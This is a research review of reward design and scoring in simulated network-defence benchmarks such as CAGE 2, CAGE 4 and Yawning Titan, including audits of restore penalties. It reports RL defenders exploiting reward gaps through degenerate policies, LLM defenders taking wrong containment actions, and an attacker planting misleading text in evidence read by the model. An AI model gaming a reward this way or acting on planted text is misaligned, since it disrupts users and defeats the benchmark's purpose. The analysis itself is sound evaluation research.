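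How much the worst cases matter depends on what an operator most wants to avoid. The sparse positive defenders suffered 0.28 Impacts on the operational server per episode, against 0.03 for defenders trained on the standard reward. But red gained privileged access to enterprise hosts only 1.3 times per episode instead of 21.8, and to the operational server 0.3 times instead of 8.1. Bates and colleagues suggest that the standard reward may teach blue to give up enterprise hosts and hold the attacker next to its target, which they consider untenable in a real network. A factory owner who cared only about keeping the production line running might still choose the standard defenders because they allowed fewer Impacts, which the ground truth score doesn't count.

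Defenders trained on the sparse rewards that penalise Impact suffered more Impacts. Those trained only to avoid Impact suffered 4.9 per episode, and those trained on the combined reward 2.6. As with the sparse negative reward in Yawning Titan, a rare penalty at the end of a long chain of events gave blue little information about how to break the chain earlier.

A larger problem with treating the standard reward's result as typical is that another defender scored much better and used Restore far less. Bates and colleagues also scored the MiniCAGE defenders with the original CAGE 2 formula, and those trained on that formula averaged −0.99 per step, or about −99 over a 100-step episode. Restores account for about 86 of those points. The retrained competition winner in the 2023 study scored −16.0 over the same length against the same kind of attacker, so it cannot have used Restore more than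 16 times in an average episode.

The code and the algorithms' settings differ, and the competition winner had its special decoy rule. But a plain PPO agent in *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) scored −21.5 on CAGE 2 after 300,000 training steps, while the MiniCAGE defenders trained for 2.5 million. The standard reward can evidently train much better defenders than the ones in this comparison. Sparse rewards might also do better with more careful training, so the 9% advantage may change in either direction.

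### The limits Bates and colleagues set

Bates and colleagues used the default settings of a standard software library for both algorithms, apart from a few changes to DQN, and acknowledge that tuning could improve any individual result. They recommend sparse rewards by default, provided that the reward matches the defender's goal and the agent encounters it often enough during training to learn from it.

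The second condition holds in these gyms partly because every episode begins at or near the goal. If blue instead took over a 50-node network that red held completely, it could restore one node per step, but red would retake one in 90% of steps. Blue would gain a tenth of a node per step on average and need roughly 500 steps to clear the network, so in a 100-step episode it would never earn a point under the sparse positive reward. An organisation that calls for help after an intrusion also starts far from the goal, and Bates and colleagues accept that their result may not carry over to such problems.

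The simulator also provides information that a real defender lacks. Calculating the ground truth score requires the true number of compromised machines, both during and at the end of each step, and Bates and colleagues intend it only for training and evaluation. The sparse positive reward requires knowing whether the network is completely clean. This is easy to check in a simulator, but calculating the reward from alerts on a real network would reward blue for every step on which red stayed hidden. Real attackers also don't take turns, which is why Bates and colleagues regard the results as a reason to test sparse rewards in more realistic environments as those become available.

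### Added rewards that guide training

Other researchers have kept the original reward and added to it to speed up learning. Martinez and colleagues tested potential-based shaping, the only kind of addition that preserves the best policy in every task. Their potential is the negative of a threat score, which rises with the severity of the compromises blue can see and the importance of the hosts involved. They tested it at three strengths on CAGE 1 and CAGE 2. They also tested their own bonus, which uses a language model during training. The table gives average scores after 300,000 steps.

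| Setting | Plain PPO | Best potential-based shaping | Bonus from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, direct attacker | −25.9 | −34.4 | −22.3 |
| CAGE 1, meandering attacker | −27.7 | −18.0 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, direct attacker | −21.5 | −24.7 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, meandering attacker | −30.4 | −34.2 | −28.6 |

Potential-based shaping did worse than plain PPO in three of the four settings. Such shaping provably leaves blue's optimal policy unchanged, but it isn't guaranteed to help blue learn that policy faster. The potential came from blue's partial observations, so the shaping may have given blue little information it didn't already have.

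For the language-model bonus, the system collects moments during training when red has just spread to a new host and periodically asks Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite how to respond. If PPO then chooses a recommended action on such a host, blue receives up to 0.01 extra points. The finished defender runs without the language model. The bonus is not potential-based, and Martinez and colleagues don't claim that it preserves the best policy, but it is too small to distort blue's incentives much. Blue would lose at least 0.1 points for each step that red kept root on another host, ten or more times the bonus it could earn by letting red in.

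The bonus does favour restoring, because the system gives Restore the full bonus on a newly compromised host that the language model's latest advice leaves out. This reduces the effective penalty for a restore from 1 point to 0.99. It is hard to see how such a small change could raise the score from −27.7 to −9.7, so an independent replication would be useful. The advantages of two to four points over plain PPO in the other settings deserve less weight, because each evaluation covered only 20 episodes and single-episode scores vary by several points.

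Two other projects use shaping mainly to save computing time. Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, apply potential-based shaping to a procedure in which attackers and defenders repeatedly learn responses to each other. Every round requires new training, so faster learning reduces the total computing time. Dasgupta (2026), in *Improving Resilience Against Cyber-attacks via Reward-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, periodically adds information about node importance and compromises to the reward, and reports faster learning and more effective defenders on several simulated network layouts.

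A language model can also set the reward values. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a description of a simulator called Cyberwheel and asked it to make the defender more proactive. The simulated network has 15 hosts, and the defender can place a decoy, remove one or do nothing.

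| Reward table | Place a decoy | Remove a decoy | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline from human experts | −20 | −1 | 0 |
| Proactive, version 1 | +20, then +2 per step | −10, then −2 per step | −5, then −1 per step |
| Proactive, version 2 | −5, then −0.5 per step | −10 | −5, then −1 per step |

The three tables reverse the incentive against placing decoys. In the first proactive version, a decoy that blue places with 50 steps to go earns 120 points even if the attacker never touches it, whereas Impact, the attacker's most damaging action, has a value of 50 in the baseline. In the second version, blue loses points for placing a decoy but always loses more for doing nothing, even on a quiet network.

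Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that rewards from a language model can lead to effective defence against different kinds of attacker. Under the first proactive table, a rising return in training is weak evidence for that, because a defender could earn it by placing decoys without regard to the attacker. Counting the real hosts that the attacker reached would distinguish effective defence from indiscriminate decoy placement.

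## How often trained defenders restore hosts

Bates and colleagues also counted the actions their trained defenders took in each 100-step episode. These counts show how often a defender interrupted the people who use the network, which returns and ground truth scores do not measure. They claim that defenders trained on sparse rewards can "make sparing use of costly defensive actions" even though those rewards contain no penalty for restoring. The counts support this claim in some settings but contradict it in the most common setting.

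### Restores in Yawning Titan

The table gives the average number of restores per 100 steps when blue could also scan and place decoys. Each figure is an average over the five network sizes.

| Training reward | Red moves first | Blue moves first | Alternating order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 100 | 0.6 | 59 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 100 | 33 | 74 |
| Sparse negative | 68 | 43 | 82 |
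| Dense negative | 88 | 60 | 89 |
| Complex dense negative | 81 | 41 | 81 |

When red moved first, which is the standard order, defenders trained on either of the two best sparse rewards restored a node at every step. They had learned to reset the entry node over and over, which is the optimal policy under those rewards. If that node were a company's mail gateway, nobody would receive any mail. These defenders get the best possible ground truth score because it does not penalise restores.

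The defenders trained on dense rewards restored hosts less often, but not to protect service. Under the complex dense reward, constant restoring would have lost 50 points per episode, while the average defender trained on this reward lost 658. Only about 45 of those points came from its own actions, and most of the rest came from nodes that red held. Compared with constant restoring, it saved about five points on actions but let red spread through the network.

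The sparse positive defenders did much better when blue moved first. They almost never restored hosts, because they could place decoys before red arrived, and they did so on 99 of 100 steps. Decoys also cause some disruption, and the complex dense reward penalises each one half as much as a restore. With that penalty, 99 decoys would lose about 25 points, half as much as constant restoring.

In the alternating order, the two best sparse rewards again led to fewer restores than the dense rewards, although 59 and 74 restores in 100 steps is still a lot. Without a penalty on restores, the number depends on whether another action protects the network better, and blue had such an action only when it moved first.

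### Restores in MiniCAGE

MiniCAGE has more kinds of machine than Yawning Titan, so the counts also show where the defenders restored.

| Average per 100 steps | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Sparse negative | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restores of user machines | 62.9 | 62.9 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| Restores of enterprise hosts | 3.0 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 57.4 |
| Restores of the operational server | 0.4 | 7.2 | 17.2 | 11.9 |
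| All restores | 66.3 | 75.2 | 28.6 | 85.6 |
| Remove | 15.4 | 10.6 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Decoys | 7.5 | 7.2 | 15.6 | 5.7 |

The sparse positive defenders restored machines about 22% less often than those trained on the standard reward, so the claim of sparing use holds here as a comparison. But they still spent two turns out of three restoring a machine. About 95% of those restores were of user machines. If they were spread evenly over the five machines in the user subnet, each person working there would have their machine restored every eight steps.

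The standard defenders concentrated on the enterprise subnet. If they spread their restores evenly over its three servers, each server was reset about every five steps. A Restore takes one step in CAGE 2 but five in CAGE 4, where restoring this often would have kept those servers out of service almost continuously.

Many of these restores were unnecessary. Red gained administrator access about 22 times per episode against the sparse positive defenders and 34 times against the standard ones. Only Restore can evict red at that level, and one restore is enough each time. At least 44 of the 66 restores, and 51 of the 86, must therefore have been used on machines where red had ordinary user access or none. Remove, which neither reward penalises, would have worked against ordinary access. Since blue often can't tell which kind of access red has, some of these extra restores were reasonable precautions.

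The sparse negative defenders restored hosts least often of the four groups but allowed the most Impacts, 4.9 per episode, so a low restore count is not a good sign on its own.

### Ranking the two MiniCAGE defenders

The sparse positive and standard defenders fail in different ways.

| Average per 100-step episode | Sparse positive | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Impacts on the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |
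| Times red gained administrator access to the operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Times red gained it on enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Times red gained it on user machines | 20.64 | 4.20 |
| Restores | 66.3 | 85.6 |

Roughly one episode in four has an Impact under the sparse positive defenders, assuming no episode has more than one, compared with one in 33 under the standard defenders. A company with customer records on its enterprise servers might accept the extra Impacts to keep red off those servers, but a factory owner who cared only about the production line would not. Neither defender is better on every row, so ranking them requires deciding how many enterprise break-ins are as bad as one Impact.

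The CAGE 2 weights are one such decision. Multiplying the published counts by those weights gives an estimated loss for the sparse positive defenders of

$$0.1(20.64) + 1.31 + 0.33 + 10(0.28) + 66.33 \approx 73$$

and for the standard defenders of

$$0.1(4.20) + 21.80 + 8.12 + 10(0.03) + 85.58 \approx 116$$

The sparse positive defenders scored worse on average than the standard defenders, although this estimate puts them 43 points ahead. When Bates and colleagues scored both groups directly with the CAGE 2 formula, the sparse positive defenders averaged −1.37 per step, or about −137 per episode, against −99 for the standard defenders.

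The estimate leaves out the three ordinary operational hosts, but they could add at most 0.3 points per step, or 30 per episode, less than half of the 64-point error for the sparse positive defenders. A more likely cause is that the counts record how often red gained administrator access, while the formula deducts points for every step that ends with red still holding it. If blue restores a server in the same step as the break-in, blue loses no points, so the estimate overstates the standard defenders' losses. If red stays for 40 steps after one break-in, the estimate counts only one of those steps. The two sets of figures may also come from different evaluation runs.

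The direct scores don't settle the ranking either, because the medians reverse the order given by the averages. The median score per episode is about −97 with the sparse positive reward and −109 with the standard reward, so a minority of very bad results pulls the sparse average down. Bates and colleagues attribute this to the large penalty for Impact, but at 0.28 Impacts per episode, that penalty explains only about 3 of the 40 points between the sparse median and average. Long periods of administrator access on servers would explain more.

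Which group scores better also depends on the penalty for a restore. If the restore counts and the direct scores describe the same defenders, the sparse positive group lost about 71 points per episode to things other than restores, and the standard group lost about 13. The sparse positive group used 19 fewer restores, so the two average scores would be about equal if each restore lost 3 points instead of 1. An organisation that considered a restore more than three times as bad as one step of red controlling a server would prefer the sparse positive defenders.

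### Wrong incentives or too little training

Bates and colleagues attribute the restores on servers to the standard reward, under which a restore makes up for its penalty much sooner on a server than on a user machine. This explanation fits where the restores happened but not how many there were, because restoring 86 times is a poor way to maximise this reward, and other defenders trained on it did much better.

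Kiely and colleagues report that the winner of the 2022 competition averaged about −13.8 over 100 steps against the direct attacker, which MiniCAGE also used, and about −16.6 against the meandering one. Each restore subtracts one point, so the winner can't have restored more than 13 times in an average episode against the direct attacker. Researchers later retrained it on the corrected simulator, and that version scored −16.0. The organisers' basic PPO defender averaged −30.2, which rules out more than 30 restores per episode on average.

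*Beyond CAGE* provides a closer comparison. A team at Apple trained a single PPO defender with the same software library that Bates and colleagues used. After a search for good training settings, it scored −17.0 against the direct attacker. Bates and colleagues did no such search, and their defenders scored more than 80 points lower on the same formula, so most of the 86 restores look like a training failure rather than behaviour that the reward favours.

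The reward may still be part of the problem. A reward that leads to good defenders only after careful tuning is harder to use, and Bates and colleagues suggest that its conflicting signals may confuse training. The simulators also differ, and running the competition winner in MiniCAGE would show how much of the gap comes from that difference.

The two restore counts may also change differently with more training. The standard reward deducts a point for each needless restore, so a better-trained defender should restore less. The sparse positive reward gives defenders no such incentive, so they might keep restoring about as often however long they train.

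The strongest CAGE 2 defenders seem to learn from the penalty for restoring hosts. The Apple team counted how often its six defenders restored a host that red had not compromised, and found between 0.23 and 0.60 such mistakes per 100-step game. The same defenders made unpenalised mistakes more often, using Remove on clean hosts up to 6.3 times per game and acting on hosts that red couldn't reach up to 11 times. The team suspects that the penalty taught the defenders to avoid wrong restores.

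Those counts are a poor guide to overall quality, though. One of the six defenders never wasted a Remove, never targeted an unreachable host and never idled, yet it had the worst total score. It relied too heavily on Monitor, while the other five favoured decoys.

Kiely and colleagues found several ways to score well with few restores. The winner mostly analysed hosts and used Remove before red could escalate. The second- and third-placed defenders relied more on decoys, which take blue one step to place and usually delay red by at least two. Almost every defender scored exactly 0 against the attacker that does nothing, so those defenders never restored a machine because of a false alarm.

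### The restore-only rule and other crude policies

The organisers of CAGE 2 supplied a baseline whose only response is Restore. It decides from the latest observation in about six microseconds, which the Apple team compares to responding immediately to a known alert. The table lists it with the other baselines.

| Defender | Direct attacker, 30 steps | Meandering attacker, 30 steps | Direct attacker, 100 steps | Meandering attacker, 100 steps |
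|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' PPO | −8.8 | −7.3 | −30.2 | −22.2 |
| Restore only | −58.3 | −44.3 | −184.3 | −192.6 |
| Random actions | −154.1 | −33.4 | −726.9 | −566.4 |
| Never acting | −218.7 | −39.3 | −1,134.0 | −972.4 |

Over 100 steps, restoring on every alert scores far better than doing nothing but far worse than a trained defender. Against the meandering attacker over 30 steps, however, doing nothing scores five points better than restoring on every alert, and acting randomly scores better than either. That attacker spends the early part of the episode on user machines, where blue loses only 0.1 points for each step of root access. A short test would therefore favour a defender that ignores the intrusion until it is too late.

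The restore-only rule's one advantage is that it doesn't depend on the details of the network. When the Apple team swapped two enterprise servers, the rule's score changed by only a few percent, while one trained defender's total across the six test settings fell from −58.6 to −183.6. The defender had learned which decoys worked on which server, and the swap made this knowledge useless. Its total was still much better than the rule's, which was about −824 before the swap.

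Other crude policies exploit a missing or badly chosen penalty. In Yawning Titan, for example, a defender can disconnect every node when isolation carries no penalty. In CAGE 2, a defender can ignore the hosts that carry small penalties, as Bates and colleagues' standard defenders partly did by concentrating on servers. Such a policy would score well under a heavy Impact weighting until an attacker found a way past it.

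### Language models that avoid restoring

Language models can play the defender without training in the simulator, so the reward never shapes their behaviour. Castro and colleagues compared the actions of OpenAI's o3-mini with those of KEEP, a defender trained by reinforcement learning that was among the best entries in CAGE 4, using one 500-step episode for each. KEEP was mostly passive. It relied on Monitor, Sleep and Remove, and seemed to use Restore and traffic blocks only as last resorts. o3-mini preferred to place decoys and analyse hosts, and avoided Restore.

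This restraint may have come from the prompt, which told the model that Restore and traffic blocks could disrupt users. Castro and colleagues suspect that this wording discouraged it from using either action. They also left Sleep out of its options to keep it active, and left out Monitor because the simulator runs it automatically at every step. The model explained each of its choices, and when the researchers grouped 499 explanations by similarity, 93 of them, nearly a fifth, fell into a group about trying to work out why decoys or analyses had failed.

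Avoiding restores did not make language models good defenders. A full team of GPT-4o-mini agents averaged −2,547 across several attackers, against −493 for a team of KEEP agents. Against an attacker that prioritised Impact, the language-model team scored worse than a network with no defenders at all. Castro and colleagues argue that the reward is at fault because it counts lost service and ignores how much access the attacker has. Defenders that interrupted users without stopping the attacker could also get this score, and the published totals don't separate the two explanations. One episode per model is also little evidence about CAGE 4 defenders in general, whose reference versions Rice and colleagues audited.

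### Language models that contain too much

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) reports the opposite problem in a test of language models on incident response. The model reads logs, alerts and emails about an attack in progress, and can isolate a host, block a web domain or reset a user's account. It has 15 steps to respond. Meanwhile, the attacker sends a phishing email, steals credentials, moves to other machines and finally steals data. The attacker also plants text in some of the evidence to mislead the model. Barnes tested four models on 40 episodes each.

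| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Share of the episodes with containment in which at least one was wrong | Average step of first containment | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 4.1 | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 | 3.45 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 | 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 | 2.37 |

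All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against innocent hosts, domains or users. Between 46% and 62% of containment actions came before the model had looked up trusted evidence about the target. Barnes describes this as a lack of restraint rather than a failure of detection.

He credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with partial calibration because it had the lowest rate of wrong containment. The fourth column, calculated from his figures, weakens that interpretation. Sonnet made a wrong containment in 72% of the episodes in which it acted, about the same as DeepSeek. Its overall rate is lower mostly because it contained nothing in 15 episodes, although every episode had a real attacker.

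The reward hides both failures. A correct containment earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.5, so containing a target raises the expected reward whenever

$$p \times 1 > (1-p) \times 0.5$$

where $p$ is the probability that the target is part of the attack. That holds for any $p$ above one third. The penalties for wrong actions are also capped, so after a few mistakes of one kind, further ones are free. Barnes wanted a reward that discouraged indiscriminate containment, and he accepts that a model can still score highly by trying everything. Missing the attack carries no direct penalty, but it forfeits the points for correct containment, which helps explain why the most cautious model had the lowest reward.

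The four models had not trained on this reward, so it affected their scores but not their behaviour. Barnes did train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the parts of the reward separately. It made a wrong containment in 70% of episodes and a correct one in 47.5%, which he regards as no clear improvement. His sample is small, the attacks are simulated, and his four main models date from 2025.

The prompts may matter as much as the models. Barnes's prompts listed every containment tool with examples of its use, and his models overused containment. Castro and colleagues warned their model about disruption, and it avoided the most disruptive actions. The two studies used different tasks and models, so this comparison can't prove that the wording caused the difference. A direct test would give one model the same incidents with and without the warning.

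### Counting disruption on a working network

Evaluations outside the gyms can also leave needless containment unmeasured. *PocketAgents* (2026) tests whether language-model defenders contain controlled attacks, but leaves the rate of operational false positives out of scope.

*BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) scores a defender on how far the attacker got, the damage to important systems, and the disruption caused by the defence, all measured throughout the attack. The score works for any type of defender because it doesn't use the defender's own reward. Combining the three measures into one number still requires deciding how much each one matters, as it does in the gyms. Boboila and colleagues tested their defender on two working networks built for security exercises, each with office computers and physical control equipment.

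The best language model tested had a precision of 3.8% when it worked from raw security logs, or about 25 wrong findings for every correct one. A defender that reset a machine after each finding would interrupt many innocent users. BlueSTAR therefore first condenses the logs into specific warning signs. Fixed rules then respond to familiar threats, and a language model handles those the rules don't cover.

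In one test, an attacker with a stolen password logged back in each time the defender ended the session. The defender using fixed rules kept ending the session indefinitely, much as the Yawning Titan defenders kept resetting the entry node. The language model had a record of the earlier failed responses and switched to blocking the stolen credential.

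## Audits of what a benchmark score contains

The CAGE 4 leaderboard gives one number per entry, the average of 100 episode totals. Rice and colleagues broke down that number for the two defenders that later papers most often use as baselines. KEEP, which came fifth of 14 in the competition, uses a neural network that treats the hosts and their connections as a graph. H-MARL Expert, which another team released after the competition, divides the work among several sub-policies. Both became baselines largely because other researchers can run them, whereas none of the four entries above KEEP released its code or trained weights.

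Rice, Park and Kwasinski first checked that they could reproduce the published scores. Over four runs of 100 episodes each, KEEP averaged −191.34 against a published −193.68, and H-MARL averaged −131.34 against −129.53. A defender that does nothing scores −6,592.68. They then ran both defenders on the same 100 randomly generated episodes, so that neither faced an easier set of networks. KEEP scored −187.32 and H-MARL −136.43, a gap of 50.89 points. At every step, they recorded the reward and the actions that the simulator carried out. The challenge's evaluation script doesn't save step-by-step rewards, which may be why nobody had broken the score down before.

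### The one-point charge for a Restore

TTCP states in the README that its three tables show all the rewards, but they omit the penalty for Restore. The simulator adds this penalty after calculating the others, and a code comment describes it as a flat penalty for the host's downtime. CAGE 2 also deducts one point for Restore, but its organisers published the penalty.

The charge is easy to separate from the rest of the score because it equals the number of Restores a defender orders.

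| Average per episode | KEEP | H-MARL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 187.32 | 136.43 | 50.89 |
| Restores ordered, at 1 point each | 77.46 | 37.20 | 40.26 |
| Everything else | 109.86 | 99.23 | 10.63 |

The shares follow by division:

$$\frac{77.46}{187.32} = 41.4\% \qquad \frac{37.20}{136.43} = 27.3\% \qquad \frac{40.26}{50.89} = 79\%$$

Restores therefore account for about two-fifths of KEEP's loss, just over a quarter of H-MARL's, and about four-fifths of the gap between them. On the penalties that the README lists, the two are only 10.63 points apart, which is less than the 14.9 points between two runs of the same KEEP policy on the same episodes that differed only in their random choices of action. Someone who knew only the README would still conclude from the scores that H-MARL keeps users working much better than KEEP does.

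This divides up an existing total, and Rice and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain why KEEP restores more often. It also doesn't predict the scores under a reward without the charge, because defenders trained on that reward might restore more.

### Charges for Restores that never happen

According to the README, agents should wait for one action to finish before choosing another, but the simulator doesn't enforce this. If an agent receives a new order while it is busy, the simulator discards the order without an error message and logs a Sleep for that step. The action charge still includes the discarded orders. Rice and colleagues tested this by sending four Restores to an agent that was still carrying out an earlier one. Each extra Restore lowered blue's score by a point without changing what the agent did.

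An agent that orders a Restore at every step of a 500-step episode completes 100 Restores, because each takes five steps, but loses 500 points in penalties.

Blue can avoid this only if it knows when an agent is busy. The simulator's raw output contains a flag for this, but the standard list of numbers that TTCP documents for learning agents leaves it out. An agent that relies on the documented list must track how long each of its actions takes. KEEP and H-MARL both include code that reads the flag and holds back new orders. Rice, Park and Kwasinski switched that check off without retraining either defender.

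| | KEEP | H-MARL |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the busy check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Score without it | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Points lost | 99.58 | 145.98 |
| Restores sent to busy agents | 102.58 | 145.98 |

With the check off, H-MARL's agents carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes as they did with it on, so nothing changed for users or the attacker. Its loss still more than doubled, entirely because of charges for Restores that never ran. KEEP's random choices changed slightly without the check, so its extra charges (103.45 points) don't exactly match its extra loss, but the difference is indistinguishable from zero.

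With both checks off, the gap between the two defenders shrinks from 50.89 points to 4.49. A new defender without such a check could score far worse than either of them while protecting the network just as well.

The check also matters during training. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch with and without it, using four random seeds. The version trained without the check scored higher on all four seeds after 100 updates, but lower on all four from 200 updates onwards. At 400 updates it averaged −707.6, against −457.8 for the version trained with the check, even though both were tested with it. When tested without the check, the agents trained without it still sent 152 Restores per episode to busy agents, so losing points for these actions over 400 updates had not taught them to stop.

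The experiment can't show that the charge caused the slower learning, because removing KEEP's check changes several things at once. The check also skips every busy step in the training data and credits the reward from those steps to the agent's next decision. The sample of four seeds is small, too.

Discarded orders also affect how to interpret the comparison in which KEEP appeared mostly passive beside OpenAI's o3-mini. Castro and colleagues counted Sleep among KEEP's main actions, but KEEP has no Sleep action. Rice and colleagues think the counts came from the simulator's log, where a Sleep can mean that an agent was busy with a longer action. In their own runs, KEEP completed an average of 77 Restores and 103 Removes per episode. With those averages, KEEP looks much less like a defender that restores only as a last resort, although the earlier comparison covered a single episode.

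### More accurate restores and a lower score

One way to judge Restores without using the reward is to count how many were used on a compromised host. Rice and colleagues count a Restore as correct if red was on the host one step before the Restore finished. By this standard, 45.6% of KEEP's Restores were correct.

They then added a simple rule to KEEP. The rule uses the simulator's true state, which no real defender could see, and triggers a Restore whenever an agent's zone contains a compromised host. Otherwise, KEEP chooses the action. With the rule, 65.2% of Restores were correct, but the score fell by 332.97 points.

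The rule had been sending orders whether or not the agents were busy. It issued 401.8 Restores per episode, but the simulator carried out only about 74. A second version sent orders only when an agent was free. The table compares the two versions with KEEP alone, using figures calculated from the published differences.

| Average per episode | KEEP alone | Rule that doesn't wait | Rule that waits |
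|---|---|---|---|
| Restores charged | 77.5 | 441.9 | 114.4 |
| Share of Restores that were correct | 45.6% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Score | −187.3 | −520.3 | −192.8 |
| Score without the Restore charge | −109.9 | −78.4 | −78.5 |

The two versions of the rule carried out identical actions in all 100 episodes. The 327-point difference between their scores consists entirely of penalties for Restore actions that were never carried out.

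The version that waits made about twice as many correct Restores as KEEP, and users lost about 31 fewer points to failures and attacks. However, it made 37 more Restores in total, and each one was charged 1 point but saved only about 0.85 points elsewhere on average. Its score was 5.5 points below KEEP's, well within the noise.

The rule would have scored higher than KEEP with a penalty of 0.5 points per Restore, and clearly lower with a penalty of 2 points. These comparisons hold the behaviour fixed, and the break-even penalty of 0.85 points is uncertain, somewhere between roughly 0.4 and 1.3. Even so, whether the more accurate defender also scores higher depends on the Restore penalty, which is missing from the README's reward tables.

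Ignoring the busy flag can also mislead researchers about whether a human supervisor would help. In a gentler version of the experiment, the rule left at least 32 steps between its orders to the same agent. Added to H-MARL, it lowered the score by 24.3 points when it didn't wait for free agents. When it did wait, the score rose by 3.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. A researcher who had tried only the rule that didn't wait might have concluded that supervision makes H-MARL worse. Rice and colleagues say they drew several mistaken conclusions of this kind from their own early runs.

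The accuracy figure depends on what counts as a correct Restore. Counting a Restore as correct whenever an alert has named the host since its last cleaning raises KEEP's figure from 45.6% to 71.6%. But simulated users also set off alerts, so this standard credits a defender for wiping uncompromised machines after a false alarm.

### The same charge under a harsher attacker

Rice and colleagues also built a more destructive attacker called Wrecker. It breaks in and escalates more often, and it keeps returning to hosts it already controls. When it has root on a host but hasn't finished scanning the subnet, Wrecker chooses Impact 55% of the time, compared with 25% for the standard attacker.

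| Average per episode | KEEP, standard attacker | KEEP, Wrecker | H-MARL, standard attacker | H-MARL, Wrecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 187.3 | 1,115.7 | 136.4 | 842.8 |
| Restore charge | 77.5 | 74.0 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Charge as a share of the loss | 41.4% | 6.6% | 27.3% | 4.9% |
| Everything else | 109.9 | 1,041.7 | 99.2 | 801.9 |

Neither defender changed how often it restored by much. The Restore penalty's share of the total loss fell because the other losses grew eight- or ninefold, while blue still lost one point per Restore. Restore penalties account for only about 33 of the 273 points between KEEP and H-MARL under Wrecker, or 12%.

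Restoring is also much more valuable against Wrecker. The rule that waits for free agents and leaves 32 steps between orders gained 12.5 points over KEEP alone against the standard attacker and 624.9 against Wrecker. KEEP nevertheless restored slightly less often under Wrecker's heavier attack, which suggests that the restore rate it learned was wrong for that attacker.

The less damage an attacker does, the more the score depends on how blue orders its Restores. Against an attacker that concentrates on a single restricted zone, KEEP lost only 98.5 points, and lost another 87.4 when its busy check was switched off. The official evaluation uses only the standard attacker, so the ranking partly reflects a penalty that would hardly matter in a more destructive attack.

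### Reward errors in CAGE 2

In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) corrected the code of CAGE 2 and built MiniCAGE, the faster version used in the sparse-reward experiments. They found a fault in the reward calculation. Blue should lose points according to which hosts red exploits, but only certain types of exploit reliably trigger the penalty. A defender trained on the faulty code could learn that some break-ins don't matter.

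The paper says that faults in the simulator probably influenced the strategies defenders learned, but it doesn't measure this effect. It also doesn't identify the exploits involved, leaving the details to the code repository. Part of the inconsistency could come from the intended rule, since blue loses nothing until red has root and only some exploits give red root immediately.

Other faults affected the reward indirectly, by distorting the information blue received about the network. Red's break-ins were harder to detect on some hosts than they should have been. The Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus* developer guide adds that Remove reported success even when it had failed, so blue could not tell from the report when it needed to use Restore instead.

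Claypoole and colleagues found that two of the top CAGE 2 defenders used many Restores they didn't need. About 65–70% of their Restores were on hosts where red had only ordinary access and Remove would have worked without a penalty. A defender that can't trust the reports from Remove has a reason to use Restore instead, but nobody has tested whether these two learned to do so for that reason.

The guide also describes the 10-point penalty for Impact differently from the organisers. Their formula applies it only in steps when red performs Impact, but in the guide's description it continues at every step until blue restores the operational server. The organisers' attackers repeat Impact as long as they can, so both versions give nearly the same score against them. If an attacker performed Impact once and then stayed quiet for 20 steps, blue would lose 10 points under the formula and about 200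 under the guide's version. Restoring the server, which loses blue 1 point, would then be worth far more than the published ratio of ten Restores per Impact suggests. The guide states that its description of the rules is to the best of its writers' knowledge.

The available evidence suggests that faults in CAGE 2 can shift scores, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the fault in the reward. In August 2022 the organisers repaired an exploit that failed on two user machines and removed a false sign of scanning at the start of an episode. When the competition winner was retrained after these fixes, it scored about two points worse against the direct attacker and almost the same against the meandering one. Training the same agent on the old code reproduced the original score, so the fixes caused the drop.

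Emerson and colleagues also compared MiniCAGE with the original simulator, using three simple scripted defenders against two attackers. The average rewards agreed within the margin of error. If the original still had its faults in that comparison, they made little difference to the simple defenders' rewards, but a trained defender has much more opportunity to adapt to a fault. A direct test would train the same algorithm separately on the faulty and corrected rewards, then run both defenders on the corrected version.

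### Replies from the maintainers

The CAGE 4 maintainers had answered some of these points in the project's public issue tracker before the audit, and Rice and colleagues report the replies. In April 2024, someone asked what happens when an agent receives a new action before finishing the current one. The challenge lead replied that the simulator ignores additional actions while a blue agent is carrying one out, and the maintainers closed the issue as intended behaviour.

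Another user noticed that Restore was the only blue action with a cost, and that the simulator didn't charge for Restores by the blue agents it ran itself. The maintainers replied that they would update the documentation but probably leave the code alone, because changing it would make agents impossible to compare after the challenge. They closed the issue on 1 May 2024, during the competition, when TTCP had promised not to change the code unless absolutely necessary. The README's reward tables still omitted the charge in the October 2025 version of the code that Rice, Park and Kwasinski audited.

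Two other reports about the reward had no reply when Rice and colleagues checked in October 2026. According to one, the simulator applies the requested action's penalty even when the action is invalid, so an impossible Restore still loses a point. According to the other, the evaluation script adds up the rewards returned by the entrant's own code rather than those calculated by the simulator. An entrant could therefore change its score, although the audit doesn't identify anyone who did.

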